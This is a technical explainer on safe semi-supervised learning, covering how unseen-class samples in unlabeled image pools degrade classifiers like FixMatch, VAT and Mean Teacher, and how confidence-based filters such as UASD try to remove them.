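# Filtering unseen-class samples out of unlabeled data in safe semi-supervised learning

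## Semi-supervised learning and the problem of unseen classes

Semi-supervised learning is a way to train a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, when labels are scarce. The training data consist of a small labeled set, in which a person has marked the class of every example, and a much larger unlabeled pool. Photographs are easy to collect but slow to label, and a doctor has to label medical scans, so a method that also learns from the unlabeled pool can save a great deal of work.

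Most semi-supervised learning methods assume that every unlabeled sample belongs to one of the labeled classes. This assumption is often false because nobody has checked the unlabeled data, and the resulting classifier can then perform worse than one trained only on the labeled data. Researchers have developed filters that try to find samples from unseen classes and remove them or reduce their influence.

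### Learning from images without labels

Deep semi-supervised methods mostly share one training objective. Chen, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning*, write it as a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that grows as the network's output gets worse:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_l \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{labeled set}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(x,y,\theta) \;+\; \lambda_u \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{unlabeled pool}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsup}}(x,\theta)$$

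θ is the network's parameters. The first term is ordinary supervised training, usually with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The second term has to penalize the network without using the correct class, and λ_u sets the weight of that penalty. Setting λ_u to zero removes the pool from training and gives the supervised baseline, which is the same network trained on the labeled set alone. A semi-supervised method has to beat that baseline to be worth using, and Chen and colleagues add that its lead over the baseline should grow with the size of the pool.

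One of two common ways to build the second term is pseudo-labeling. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, took the class to which the network assigned the highest probability for an unlabeled image and trained on it as if it were the true label. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), this was the first use of the technique in deep learning for vision. If the network gives a photograph a 0.7 probability of being a cat, training pushes that probability toward 1. If the photograph actually shows a dog, the network becomes more confident in a mistake. The usual safeguard is to ignore pseudo-labels whose confidence falls below a threshold.

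The other way is consistency training. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after it is flipped left to right or cropped a little, so the network should give both versions the same prediction. The loss is the difference between the two predictions, for example the squared distance between their class probabilities, so it can be computed without knowing the correct class. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2017) got a steadier target by combining the network's predictions for an image across many passes through the data, each with different random distortions.

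FixMatch joins the two ideas, and most work on unseen classes either builds on it or compares itself with it. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, use batches of 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images. The labeled images go through ordinary cross-entropy training. For each unlabeled image, one step runs like this:

1. Make a weak copy of the image, with a random horizontal flip and a shift of up to 12.5%.
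2. Run the network on the weak copy to get a probability for each class.
3. If the largest probability is below 0.95, ignore the image in this step. Otherwise the top class becomes its pseudo-label.
4. Make a strong copy of the same original image, with heavy random distortions of things like color and contrast.
5. Run the network on the strong copy and take the cross-entropy between that prediction and the pseudo-label.

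In symbols, with u_b for an unlabeled image, α and A for the weak and strong distortions, q_b for the prediction on the weak copy, q̂_b for its top class and H for cross-entropy, the unlabeled loss over a batch of μB images is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b) \ge 0.95\big]\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p(y \mid A(u_b))\big)$$

and the network minimizes ℓ_s + λ_u ℓ_u, where ℓ_s is the labeled loss and λ_u is 1. The bracketed condition equals 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not. An image that misses the threshold gets another chance whenever it comes up again, and since a fresh network is rarely sure of anything, the pool tends to enter training gradually.

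Semi-supervised learning can greatly reduce error when labels are scarce. Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 40 labels, four per class, the supervised baseline misclassified 64.0% of test images and FixMatch misclassified 13.8%. With 4,000 labels, the error rates were much closer, at 12.7% and 4.3%.

In those experiments, though, every image in the pool belonged to one of the ten labeled classes, so the threshold only had to filter out confusions among them. It was also lenient. In a run with 250 labels, about 98% of the pool's images passed it by the end of training, and about 3.5% of those had the wrong pseudo-label.

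### Seen and unseen classes

A seen class occurs in the labeled set, while an unseen class occurs only in the unlabeled pool. Pools with unseen classes arise easily. *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of web pages that a crawler gathers by keyword and medical images that show a disease other than the one being diagnosed. Researchers call this setting open-set or class-mismatched semi-supervised learning, and often call the unseen-class samples outliers or out-of-distribution (OOD) samples. OOD is the broader term because it also covers inputs such as pure noise.

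The standard test case uses CIFAR-10. *OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) treats the six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) as seen, with 50, 100 or 400 labels for each, and the four vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship, truck) as unseen. The unlabeled pool contains vehicle images and the remaining animal images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if the pool includes all the vehicle images, they make up about two fifths of it.

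FixMatch might treat an unlabeled image of a truck as one of the six animals. The network ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw class scores (the logits) into probabilities that sum to one, and those probabilities cover only the six animals, with no entry for "none of these". If the truck gets 0.96 for horse, it passes the threshold, and FixMatch trains the network to classify heavily distorted versions of the truck as horses too.

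Results from different papers are comparable only when the split is the same. *Adaptive Negative Evidential Deep Learning for Open-set Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) follows the construction of Saito and colleagues, and *SSB* (2023) also divides CIFAR-10 into six seen and four unseen classes. The earlier *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) labeled the same six animals but drew its unlabeled data from only four classes, and varied how many of those four were among the six. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) takes the first five classes as seen and the last five as unseen, with 100 labels in all. In CIFAR-10's usual order, cats are then seen and dogs unseen, so the two groups are probably harder to separate than animals and vehicles.

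### What "safe" promises

Safe semi-supervised learning is semi-supervised learning that should never do worse than the supervised baseline. The concern that unlabeled data could hurt performance predates deep learning and did not originally involve unseen classes. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) analyzed mathematically how adding unlabeled data can make a classifier worse, and traced the effect to bias, the systematic part of a model's error. Li (2021), in *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning*, credits them with raising the problem and stresses that it arises even when labeled and unlabeled data come from the same distribution. One cause is a mismatch between a method's assumptions and the data.

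Li and Zhou (2011), in *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, turned the worry into a design goal. They worked with support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. The semi-supervised version uses the pool to find a boundary that runs through a sparse region of the data. With few labels there are usually several such boundaries, all of which fit the labels well, and choosing the wrong one can be costly. Li and Zhou's method keeps the whole set M of candidate labelings and looks for the labeling y of the pool that does best in the worst case:

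$$\bar y = \arg\max_{y}\; \min_{\hat y \in M}\; \big[\text{earn}(y,\hat y) - \lambda\,\text{lose}(y,\hat y)\big]$$

If candidate ŷ is the true labeling, "earn" is the accuracy that y gains over a plain SVM trained on the labeled data alone, "lose" is the accuracy it gives up, and λ sets the weight on losses. Li and Zhou prove that if the true labeling is in M and λ is at least 1, the result is never less accurate than the plain SVM. This holds because copying the plain SVM's predictions scores zero for every candidate, so the labeling with the best worst-case score must score at least zero for every candidate, including the true one.

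All of this depends on the true labeling being among the candidates, and Li and Zhou say that it often is not. Even so, across 23 data sets, their method never did significantly worse than a plain SVM, while a standard semi-supervised SVM did worse than the plain one in 12 cases with 10 labels and in 17 cases with 100. The 2015 journal version of *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt* states the aim more cautiously, calling for methods that "will not significantly reduce learning performance". Li and Zhou had also tried something closer to a filter in *Improving Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines Through Unlabeled Instances Selection*, where they used clustering to select the unlabeled samples most likely to help and left the risky ones unused.

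The early safe methods did not carry over to unseen classes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues give two reasons: these methods assumed that labeled and unlabeled data share a distribution, and they used shallow models such as SVMs and logistic regression. Unseen classes break the shared-distribution assumption. If the labels are "cat" and "dog" and the unlabeled data contains a truck, no candidate labeling is the true one, so the condition of Li and Zhou's theorem cannot hold. Guo, Zhang and colleagues proposed a deep method for this case, but its safety theorem covers the loss on the labeled set, not accuracy on new images.

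### Two goals and two measures

Papers on this problem pursue two goals, and it isn't always obvious which of them a given result supports. One is to classify new images of the seen classes correctly. The other is to recognize an image of an unseen class as foreign. The promise of safety concerns only the first. (There is a further task, open-world semi-supervised learning, in which the classifier must also sort the unseen samples into new classes of their own.)

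The measure for the first goal is closed-set accuracy, the share of correct answers on test images from the seen classes only.

The second goal needs an outlier score, a number that ranks images by how likely they are to belong to an unseen class. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unseen-class images correctly flagged against the share of seen-class images wrongly flagged as the score threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random unseen-class image gets a higher outlier score than a random seen-class one. If three cats (seen) score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and two trucks (unseen) score 0.5 and 0.9, the truck scores higher in five of the six cat-truck pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

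One measure can improve while the other gets worse. With 100 labels per class on the six/four split, Saito and colleagues found that FixMatch slightly lowered the error on seen classes, from the supervised baseline's 30.5% to 29.8%. But AUROC fell from 64.7% to 60.4%, with the same kind of outlier detector attached to both networks. FixMatch was therefore about as good as the baseline for classifying animals, but worse for detecting vehicles.

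AUROC also doesn't determine where to put a filter's cut-off. Saito and colleagues compute it on test images after training, whereas a filter is applied to the unlabeled pool while the network is still learning. The final AUROC can therefore be high even if the filter wrongly kept or rejected many samples early on.

### Why ordinary outlier detection does not transfer

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a research field of its own, but its detectors tend to fail when borrowed for safe semi-supervised learning, for reasons that Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust semi-supervised learning in open environments*. Standard detectors require an accurate classifier or plenty of labeled data from the seen classes. Some detectors need no labels, but they still need a large collection of only seen-class data, which an unlabeled pool that mixes seen and unseen classes does not provide.

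Semi-supervised learning lacks most of what makes an unseen-class detector work in the ordinary setting, and the shortage of labels alone makes detection much worse. In the experiments of Saito and colleagues, a network trained on 100 labels per animal class told animals from vehicles with an AUROC of 64.7%, compared with 89.4% when it was trained on all the animal labels.

The outliers are also in the training data. An ordinary detector is given its first truck only after training, when it can still flag the truck as unfamiliar. Here the network may have been trained for many steps to label trucks as horses, and each of those steps makes it more likely to label the next truck a horse. The drop in AUROC under FixMatch is consistent with this explanation, which Saito and colleagues give. The filter therefore has to work early in training, when the network it relies on is least accurate.

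The filtering cut-off is also awkward to tune, because tuning it by experiment would ideally use some examples known to come from unseen classes, and the labeled set has none. Saito and colleagues kept unseen-class samples out of their validation data and tuned every method on seen-class accuracy instead.

### The parts of a filter

A filter starts from an outlier score, which might come from the classifier's own output or from a separate detector. It then has to turn the score into a decision about training, and one can write that decision as a factor w(u) on each pool image's share of the loss:

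$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_s + \lambda_u \cdot \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} w(u_b)\,\ell(u_b)$$

A hard filter compares the score with a cut-off and sets w to 0 or 1. A soft weight can take any value in between, so a doubtful image can still contribute to training. FixMatch already contains a hard filter in this sense, since its 0.95 threshold sets w to 0 or 1, although Sohn and colleagues introduced the threshold to control pseudo-label quality.

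The simplest way to handle the images the filter rejects is to discard them. But a rejected image of a truck still shows edges, surfaces and shadows, and Guo, Jia and colleagues point to work that uses such images for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns general visual features from tasks that need no class labels.

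## How unseen-class samples can harm the classifier

### The loop that reinforces mistakes

When FixMatch trains the network to classify a distorted copy of a truck as a horse, the effect shows up in the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features f, and the last layer holds one vector of weights w_k for each class. The logit of class k is the product w_k · f, which is large when the features point the same way as the weights. If p_k is the probability of class k for the distorted copy and η is a small step size, gradient descent on the cross-entropy pushes the two parts as follows:

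$$f \;\to\; f + \eta\Big(w_{\text{horse}} - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big), \qquad w_{\text{horse}} \;\to\; w_{\text{horse}} + \eta\,(1-p_{\text{horse}})\,f$$

The first push changes the earlier layers so that the truck's features tend to move toward the horse weights. The second moves the horse weights toward the truck's features. Both raise the horse logit the next time the truck comes up. Other trucks have similar features and pass through the same layers, so their horse probabilities tend to rise too, and one at 0.90 may now clear the 0.95 threshold. The classifier also gets worse on the animals, because the horse weights now respond partly to things like wheels and asphalt, and a cat sitting on a road might get a slightly higher horse probability.

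Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this loop confirmation bias. The network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct. The loop reduced accuracy even though their unlabeled data contained no unseen classes. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, plain pseudo-labeling misclassified 11.4% of validation images. The error fell to 7.2% with mixup, which reduces overconfidence by training on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. With only 500 labels, mixup alone left the error at 32.1%. A batch of 100 images then contains about one with a true label, so Arazo and colleagues also required a minimum number of labeled images in every batch.

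Adding more labeled images to each batch helps less with unseen-class images, such as trucks, than with misclassified images from known classes. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, training on labeled dogs keeps moving its predictions for similar images back toward "dog". The labeled set has no trucks, and Saito and colleagues point out that an outlier has no labeled neighbors to correct its pseudo-label.

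### How the loop damages the filter

Suppose a filter drops every image for which the same network's softmax confidence is below some cut-off. If the cut-off is above 0.70, the filter removes a truck that the network labels a horse with confidence 0.70. But if that truck gets past the filter a few times, or if enough similar trucks do, its confidence rises toward 1 and the score no longer distinguishes it from a real horse. Attaching a separate detector to the network doesn't fully solve this, since the detector works from the same features, and training has moved the truck's features toward the horses'.

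Saito and colleagues found that AUROC fell on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as it had on CIFAR-10. With 80 seen classes and 100 labels per class, AUROC was 73.9% for the supervised baseline and 66.1% for FixMatch. AUROC also fell for kinds of images that the unlabeled pool never contained. When Saito and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on outliers from four other data sets, the average AUROC was 80.8% for the baseline and 73.9% for FixMatch.

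On ImageNet-30, a set of 30 classes of larger photographs, FixMatch instead raised AUROC from 80.3% to 88.6% and cut the error on seen classes from 20.9% to 12.9%. Saito and colleagues suggest that the outliers were easier to distinguish from the start, so the confidence threshold mostly let the right images through. The loop would then reinforce correct pseudo-labels instead of wrong ones. That is plausible, but the starting AUROC can't fully explain the difference, because it was almost the same on CIFAR-100 with 55 seen classes, where FixMatch lowered it from 79.9% to 75.8%.

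### The 2018 warning

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* gave the first clear warning that unseen classes can make deep semi-supervised learning worse than using no unlabeled data at all. Its motivating example is a classifier for ten people's faces, trained on a few labeled photographs of each person and a large unlabeled collection of faces that almost certainly includes none of the ten. Standard tests did not cover this case because they created unlabeled data by deleting labels from a finished data set.

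Oliver and colleagues gave each of the six animal classes 400 labels. The unlabeled pool contained four animal classes at 0% mismatch, three animal classes and one vehicle class at 25%, and four vehicle classes at 100%. Every method used the same network. They had earlier run 1,000 tuning trials for each method and another 1,000 for the supervised baseline. A poorly tuned baseline would have made harm hard to notice. All the methods they studied lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, and some fell below the baseline. They did not retune the methods for the mismatched pools, though they say retuning might have narrowed the gap.

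In *Split Batch Normalization*, Zając, Żołna and Jastrzębski (2019) repeated the experiment with two of the methods and reported the accuracies. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the tiny change to an image that would most alter the network's prediction, then trains the network to make the same prediction despite that change. Mean Teacher trains the network to match the predictions of a copy whose parameters are a running average of the network's past parameters. The supervised baseline reached 77.0% accuracy on the six animal classes, and the two methods gave these results.

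| Share of the pool's classes that are unseen | VAT | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| 25% | 76.3% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| 100% | 72.6% | 73.9% |

These are averages of only two runs, but the direction is consistent, and a single vehicle class was enough to eliminate the benefit of the unlabeled pool. Neither method assigns hard pseudo-labels, but the target for a truck is still the network's own probabilities over six animal classes, which must be wrong because a truck is none of them.

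The design is flawed because each added vehicle class replaces an animal class, so the pool gains unseen-class images and loses seen-class ones at the same time. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* criticizes later safe methods for evaluations with the same confound. The supervised baseline helps separate the two effects, at least roughly. It uses no unlabeled animal images, so their absence can take away what VAT gained from them but shouldn't push VAT below the baseline. VAT lost 6.7 points between 0% and 100% mismatch. A shortage of animal images could explain the first 2.3 points, which brought VAT down to the baseline, but the other 4.4 need a different explanation.

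Unseen-class samples don't always harm the classifier. Zając and colleagues also picked 20 random classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as the seen classes. Mean Teacher reached 64.0% accuracy with an unlabeled pool containing only unseen classes, compared with 61.5% for the baseline. In their second ImageNet task, the seen classes were animals and the unseen classes included objects such as boats and bottles. There, a pool containing only unseen classes lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 49.1%.

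### Which outliers do the most damage

In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020) asked what makes an outlier harmful. They looked at how far outliers lie from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. The 2022 version, for the data-mining conference ICDM, is titled *How Out-of-Distribution Data Hurts Semi-Supervised Learning*.

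Zhao and colleagues ran their simplest test on "two moons", a toy data set in which two interlocking crescents of points form the two classes. They used six labeled points and 2,000 unlabeled ones from the crescents, and added outliers either far from the boundary between the classes or close to it. A small network trained with VAT classified every test point correctly when the outliers were far away, even when they made up 75% of the unlabeled pool. With outliers near the boundary, accuracy was 87.3% when they made up a quarter of the pool, 83.4% at half and 82.4% at three quarters. The supervised baseline reached 84.4%, so the unlabeled data helped slightly at the lowest proportion of outliers and hurt slightly at the other two.

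The likely reason is that VAT penalizes predictions that change when a point moves slightly, which favors a boundary through empty space. Outliers between the crescents fill the space where the boundary should go, while a distant clump leaves it empty. The outliers that bend the boundary most will often be the ones that look most like a seen class, which makes them hard to filter out. Saito and colleagues say that their own detector, and probably any other, has trouble with such outliers.

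Zhao and colleagues then ran experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten labeled images per digit and an unlabeled pool in which half the images were outliers. They used pictures of clothing as the distant outliers and averages of two images of different digits, such as a 3 and a 7, as the near ones. They trained VAT and the Π-Model, a method that compares the network's predictions for two random distortions of the same image. They ran each with and without batch normalization, a standard component of image networks.

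| Method | No outliers | Clothing (distant) | Blended digits (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT, with batch normalization | 97.2% | 75.0% | 89.9% |
| VAT, without | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Π-Model, with batch normalization | 95.3% | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Π-Model, without | 95.3% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

Without batch normalization, the clothing images had almost no effect, while the blended digits lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. With batch normalization, the clothing images did more harm than the blended digits, lowering VAT's accuracy by 22 points. Zhao and colleagues state as a general finding that outliers do more harm the closer they are to the decision boundary, but their table supports this only for networks without batch normalization, and most image networks use it.

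### What batch normalization does

Batch normalization rescales each feature inside the network, using the images that happen to be in the current batch. It subtracts the batch mean μ, divides by the batch standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$\hat h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Batch normalization keeps features in a steady range and speeds up training. At test time there may be no batch, so the network uses running averages of the mean μ and standard deviation σ collected during training. The method assumes that the images come from similar distributions.

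Suppose some feature averages 2 for digits and 12 for clothing, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a batch of digits only, two digits with values 1 and 3 come out as −1 and +1 (ignoring γ and β). Now mix in an equal number of clothing images. The mean moves to 7. The variance, as in the derivation by Zhao and colleagues, becomes half of each group's variance plus a quarter of the squared distance between the group means:

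$$\sigma^2_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac12\sigma^2_{\text{digits}} + \tfrac12\sigma^2_{\text{clothing}} + \tfrac14(\mu_{\text{clothing}}-\mu_{\text{digits}})^2 = 0.5+0.5+25 = 26$$

The same two digits now have values of about −1.18 and −0.78. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, so this feature distinguishes them much less. The gap shrinks further as the outliers get farther away, and this happens even without pseudo-labels. On the two-moons data with distant outliers, batch normalization reduced VAT's accuracy from 100% to 60.7% when outliers made up a quarter of the pool, and to 50.0%, which is chance level, when they made up half.

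A common workaround is to freeze batch normalization so that unlabeled images no longer update the running averages. According to Zhao and colleagues, the code of Oliver and colleagues already did this, which means that the accuracy losses in the 2018 experiment occurred despite freezing. Freezing helped on two moons with distant outliers, but accuracy with 50% outliers was 87.0%, still well short of 100%. Zhao and colleagues print identical figures for frozen normalization with near outliers. This looks like a copying error, since the figures contradict the paper's text. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the conclusion that freezing removes only part of the effect.

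The remedy of Zhao and colleagues is weighted batch normalization. Each image i in the batch has a weight w_i, and the mean and variance become weighted averages:

$$\mu^{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad (\sigma^{w})^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i-\mu^{w})^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They prove that if every seen-class image has weight 1 and every outlier weight 0, weighted normalization gives the same result as if the outliers had never been in the batch. The proof is easy, but it is limited because such weights amount to a perfect filter. In practice, their method learns the weights by checking which ones lower the loss on labeled validation images, and it assigns one weight to each cluster of similar images rather than to each image. The same weights also scale the images' share of the training loss. With this combination, they got 100% on two moons in every condition, and on MNIST with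 75% outliers they gained about ten points over both plain VAT and the plain Π-Model. They also removed one component at a time and report that weighted normalization contributed to these gains.

Zając and colleagues proposed Split Batch Normalization, which needs no weights. It computes one mean and standard deviation from the labeled images in a batch and another from the unlabeled images. In the fully mismatched CIFAR-10 test, this raised VAT's accuracy from 72.6% to 76.6%, nearly back to the baseline's 77.0%. With a pool containing only animals, however, the same change lowered VAT's accuracy from 79.3% to 76.6%, and accuracy stayed between 76.1% and 76.6% at every level of mismatch. The split seems to have removed the pool's benefit along with its harm in this test, so the recovery doesn't show that normalization caused most of the harm.

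Zając and colleagues concluded that batch normalization is not the root cause. When they removed it from a network and trained on pools of distorted images, VAT still sometimes fell below the 73.1% baseline, such as to 69.9% with inverted colors. Those pools contained altered images of the usual classes rather than unseen classes. An animal with inverted colors might also lie close to the decision boundary, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that distant outliers are harmless without batch normalization.

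### What a filter can cure

Accuracy can fall because unseen-class images get wrong targets, because they distort the feature statistics, or because the unlabeled pool contains fewer seen-class images than it otherwise would. Filtering helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

Filters drop unseen-class images so that their wrong pseudo-labels can't affect the network. A filter doesn't have to catch every unseen-class image, because some wrong pseudo-labels change the network in ways that do no harm. One can check whether a wrong pseudo-label is harmless by comparing its gradient with those of labeled images.

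Distorted batch-normalization statistics are easier to overlook. If a filter only sets the truck image's loss to zero, the image still passes through the network with the rest of the batch, and its features affect the mean and standard deviation. The filter has to remove the image before the batch is formed, or the normalization has to use the filter's sample weights, as Zhao and colleagues do. A network without batch normalization doesn't have this problem.

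No filter can supply missing seen-class images, and one that discards seen-class images makes the shortage worse. Suppose a pool contains 6,000 animals and 4,000 vehicles, and only the animals belong to seen classes. A filter that removes 90% of the vehicles but also 20% of the animals would leave 400 vehicles and 4,800 animals. The pool would be much cleaner, but it would have lost 1,200 useful images. If the pool contains no seen-class images, even a perfect filter can only return the classifier to its supervised baseline. That would improve VAT by 4.4 points in the fully mismatched CIFAR-10 test, but worsen Mean Teacher by about 2.5 points on the 20 random ImageNet classes, where the unseen classes were helping.

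In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, FixMatch fell from 61.2% to 36.5% even though the number of seen-class images in the pool stayed the same, so having fewer seen-class images does not fully explain the harm.

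## Filtering by softmax confidence

The cheapest filter uses a number that the classifier computes anyway. For an unlabeled image u, the network produces a logit z_k for each of the K seen classes, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(u)=\frac{e^{z_k(u)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(u)}}, \qquad w(u)=\mathbb{1}\big[\max_k p_k(u)\ge\tau\big]$$

An image's softmax confidence is the largest class probability in the classifier's softmax output. The filter keeps the image if its confidence reaches a threshold τ and drops it otherwise. FixMatch already applies this rule with τ = 0.95, so its results on pools with unseen classes are also results for a softmax filter.

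### What the threshold catches and what it misses

*Semi-Supervised Learning via Weight-aware Distillation under Class Distribution Mismatch* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) splits the error of semi-supervised learning under class mismatch into pseudo-labeling error and "invasion error", the damage from unseen-class samples that get into training. A single confidence threshold has to control both errors.

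Sohn and colleagues tried eight confidence thresholds from 0.25 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and no unseen classes in the unlabeled pool. When they raised the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99, the share of wrong pseudo-labels among images that passed it fell from 3.5% to 2.1%, but test error rose slightly, from 4.8% to 5.1%. At a threshold of 0.5, every image passed by the end of training, and test error was 5.9%.

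A confidence threshold meant to catch wrong pseudo-labels also removes some unseen-class images. Confidence is low when an image has features of several classes or clear features of none. If the seen classes are six animals, a truck often has no obvious match, so the network may spread its probability over horse, deer and frog. The truck then fails the threshold, as a blurry deer would.

Other trucks get through because the softmax has to share out all of the probability among the seen classes. It depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a clear photograph of a horse has a logit of 9 for horse and 4 for each of the other five animals. Its confidence is e⁵/(e⁵ + 5), or about 0.97. A truck with a logit of 1 for horse and −4 for the others has the same confidence, although the evidence for every animal is much weaker. (The energy score, an alternative to softmax confidence, does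 take the overall size of the logits into account.)

Confidence can also be high because an image's features are unusually large. The logits are products of the class weights and the features, so multiplying the features by five also multiplies the differences between logits by five. If the horse logit exceeds each of the other five by 1, confidence is 0.35. Multiplying the features by five raises it to 0.97 without changing their direction. *InPL* (Yu, Li and Lee, 2023), a paper on pseudo-labeling when some classes are rare, cites earlier findings that confidence can become arbitrarily high far from the training data.

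Sohn and colleagues suggested better calibration as a next step, so that, for example, predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time. A later method, CaliMatch, applies calibration to safe semi-supervised learning.

### UASD: averaging predictions over training

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, tried to make softmax confidence more trustworthy by averaging it over the course of training. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Self-Distillation (UASD), gives each image the mean of the predictions from all previous epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data:

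$$q_t(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}p(y\mid x;\theta_j)$$

Here θ_j is the network at epoch j. Suppose that over four epochs the network labels a truck horse, frog, horse and deer, each time with probability 0.9 and with 0.02 for each other class. A filter that uses a single epoch would give the truck a confidence of 0.9. The averaged probability for horse, the highest of the six, is only (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.9 + 0.02)/4 = 0.46. A real horse that the network labels correctly with probability 0.9 in every epoch still averages 0.9. Averaging therefore lowers the confidence for images whose predicted label keeps changing, but it doesn't help filter out a truck that the network confidently labels horse in every epoch.

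The filter keeps an image if its averaged confidence, max q_t, is at least τ_t. UASD sets τ_t to the average confidence on held-out validation images from the seen classes and recomputes it every epoch. This avoids choosing a number like 0.95 by hand, and the threshold adjusts as the network becomes more confident. The method doesn't need examples of unseen classes, but someone must check that the validation images belong to seen classes.

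The average is a rather strict cut-off. If the confidences of seen-class images were spread evenly around their mean, about half of the seen-class images in the pool would be rejected. Many of these would be hard samples, which the current model classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and it may have the most to learn from them.

For the images that pass, UASD uses the averaged probabilities themselves as the training target, known as a soft target:

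$$\mathcal{L}=H(y,p_\theta)+w(t)\,f(x;\tau_t)\,H(q_t,p_\theta)$$

The first term is the labeled loss, f is 1 for a kept image and 0 for a rejected one, and w(t) increases gradually because early predictions are unreliable. A soft target weakens the loop that reinforces mistakes. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − q_k. With a hard pseudo-label of "horse", q is 1 for that class, so training keeps raising the truck's horse probability toward 1. With a soft target of 0.46, the gradient reaches zero when the probability is 0.46. The target can still drift upward, but only slowly, since each new epoch has a weight of 1/t in the average.

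### UASD's original results

Chen, Zhu and colleagues reused Oliver and colleagues' code and CIFAR-10 test. They compared UASD with six semi-supervised methods, including Mean Teacher and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the network's weights during training and has no outlier filter. They also removed parts of UASD to see what each contributed. The table gives error rates on the six animal classes. Each rate is the median over the last 20 epochs, averaged over five runs.

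| Method | No unseen classes in the pool | Only unseen classes in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Mean Teacher | 22.1% | 29.1% |
| SWA | 21.7% | 24.3% |
| UASD | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| UASD without the filter | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| UASD with hard targets | 21.8% | 25.5% |
| UASD with hard targets and no filter | 23.5% | 27.4% |

UASD beat the baseline in both columns, as safety requires, but the soft targets reduced the error more than the filter did. With only vehicles in the pool, removing the filter raised the error by 0.5 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, while switching to hard targets raised it by 2.9. When the pool had no vehicles to remove, the filter still lowered the error by 0.6 points, somewhat more than the standard deviation. The filter helped more with hard targets, cutting the error by 1.7 points in the first column and 1.9 in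 the second.

Filtering alone also can't explain the lower error in the second column, since even a perfect filter would only have matched the baseline. UASD did 1.2 points better, perhaps because the network learned something useful from soft targets on vehicles. The two networks used different learning rates, so tuning may also explain part of the gap.

The other methods got worse toward the end of training, as one would expect if mistakes reinforce themselves. When the pool held only vehicles, Mean Teacher's error was 26.8% at the point of lowest validation error and 29.1% over the last 20 epochs, while UASD's was 22.5% and 22.6%. Mean Teacher's average confidence on the pool was equally high at every level of mismatch, so it did not indicate whether the pool held animals or vehicles. UASD's confidence fell as the share of unseen classes rose, and its confidence histograms separated seen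 from unseen classes better than SWA's did.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured error rates in three larger tests with 100 labels per class. Two of the tests used TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Seen classes | Unlabeled pool | Baseline | Mean Teacher | SWA | UASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, half the classes unseen | 39.8% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 35.9% |
| 100 from TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet, half the classes unseen | 61.6% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
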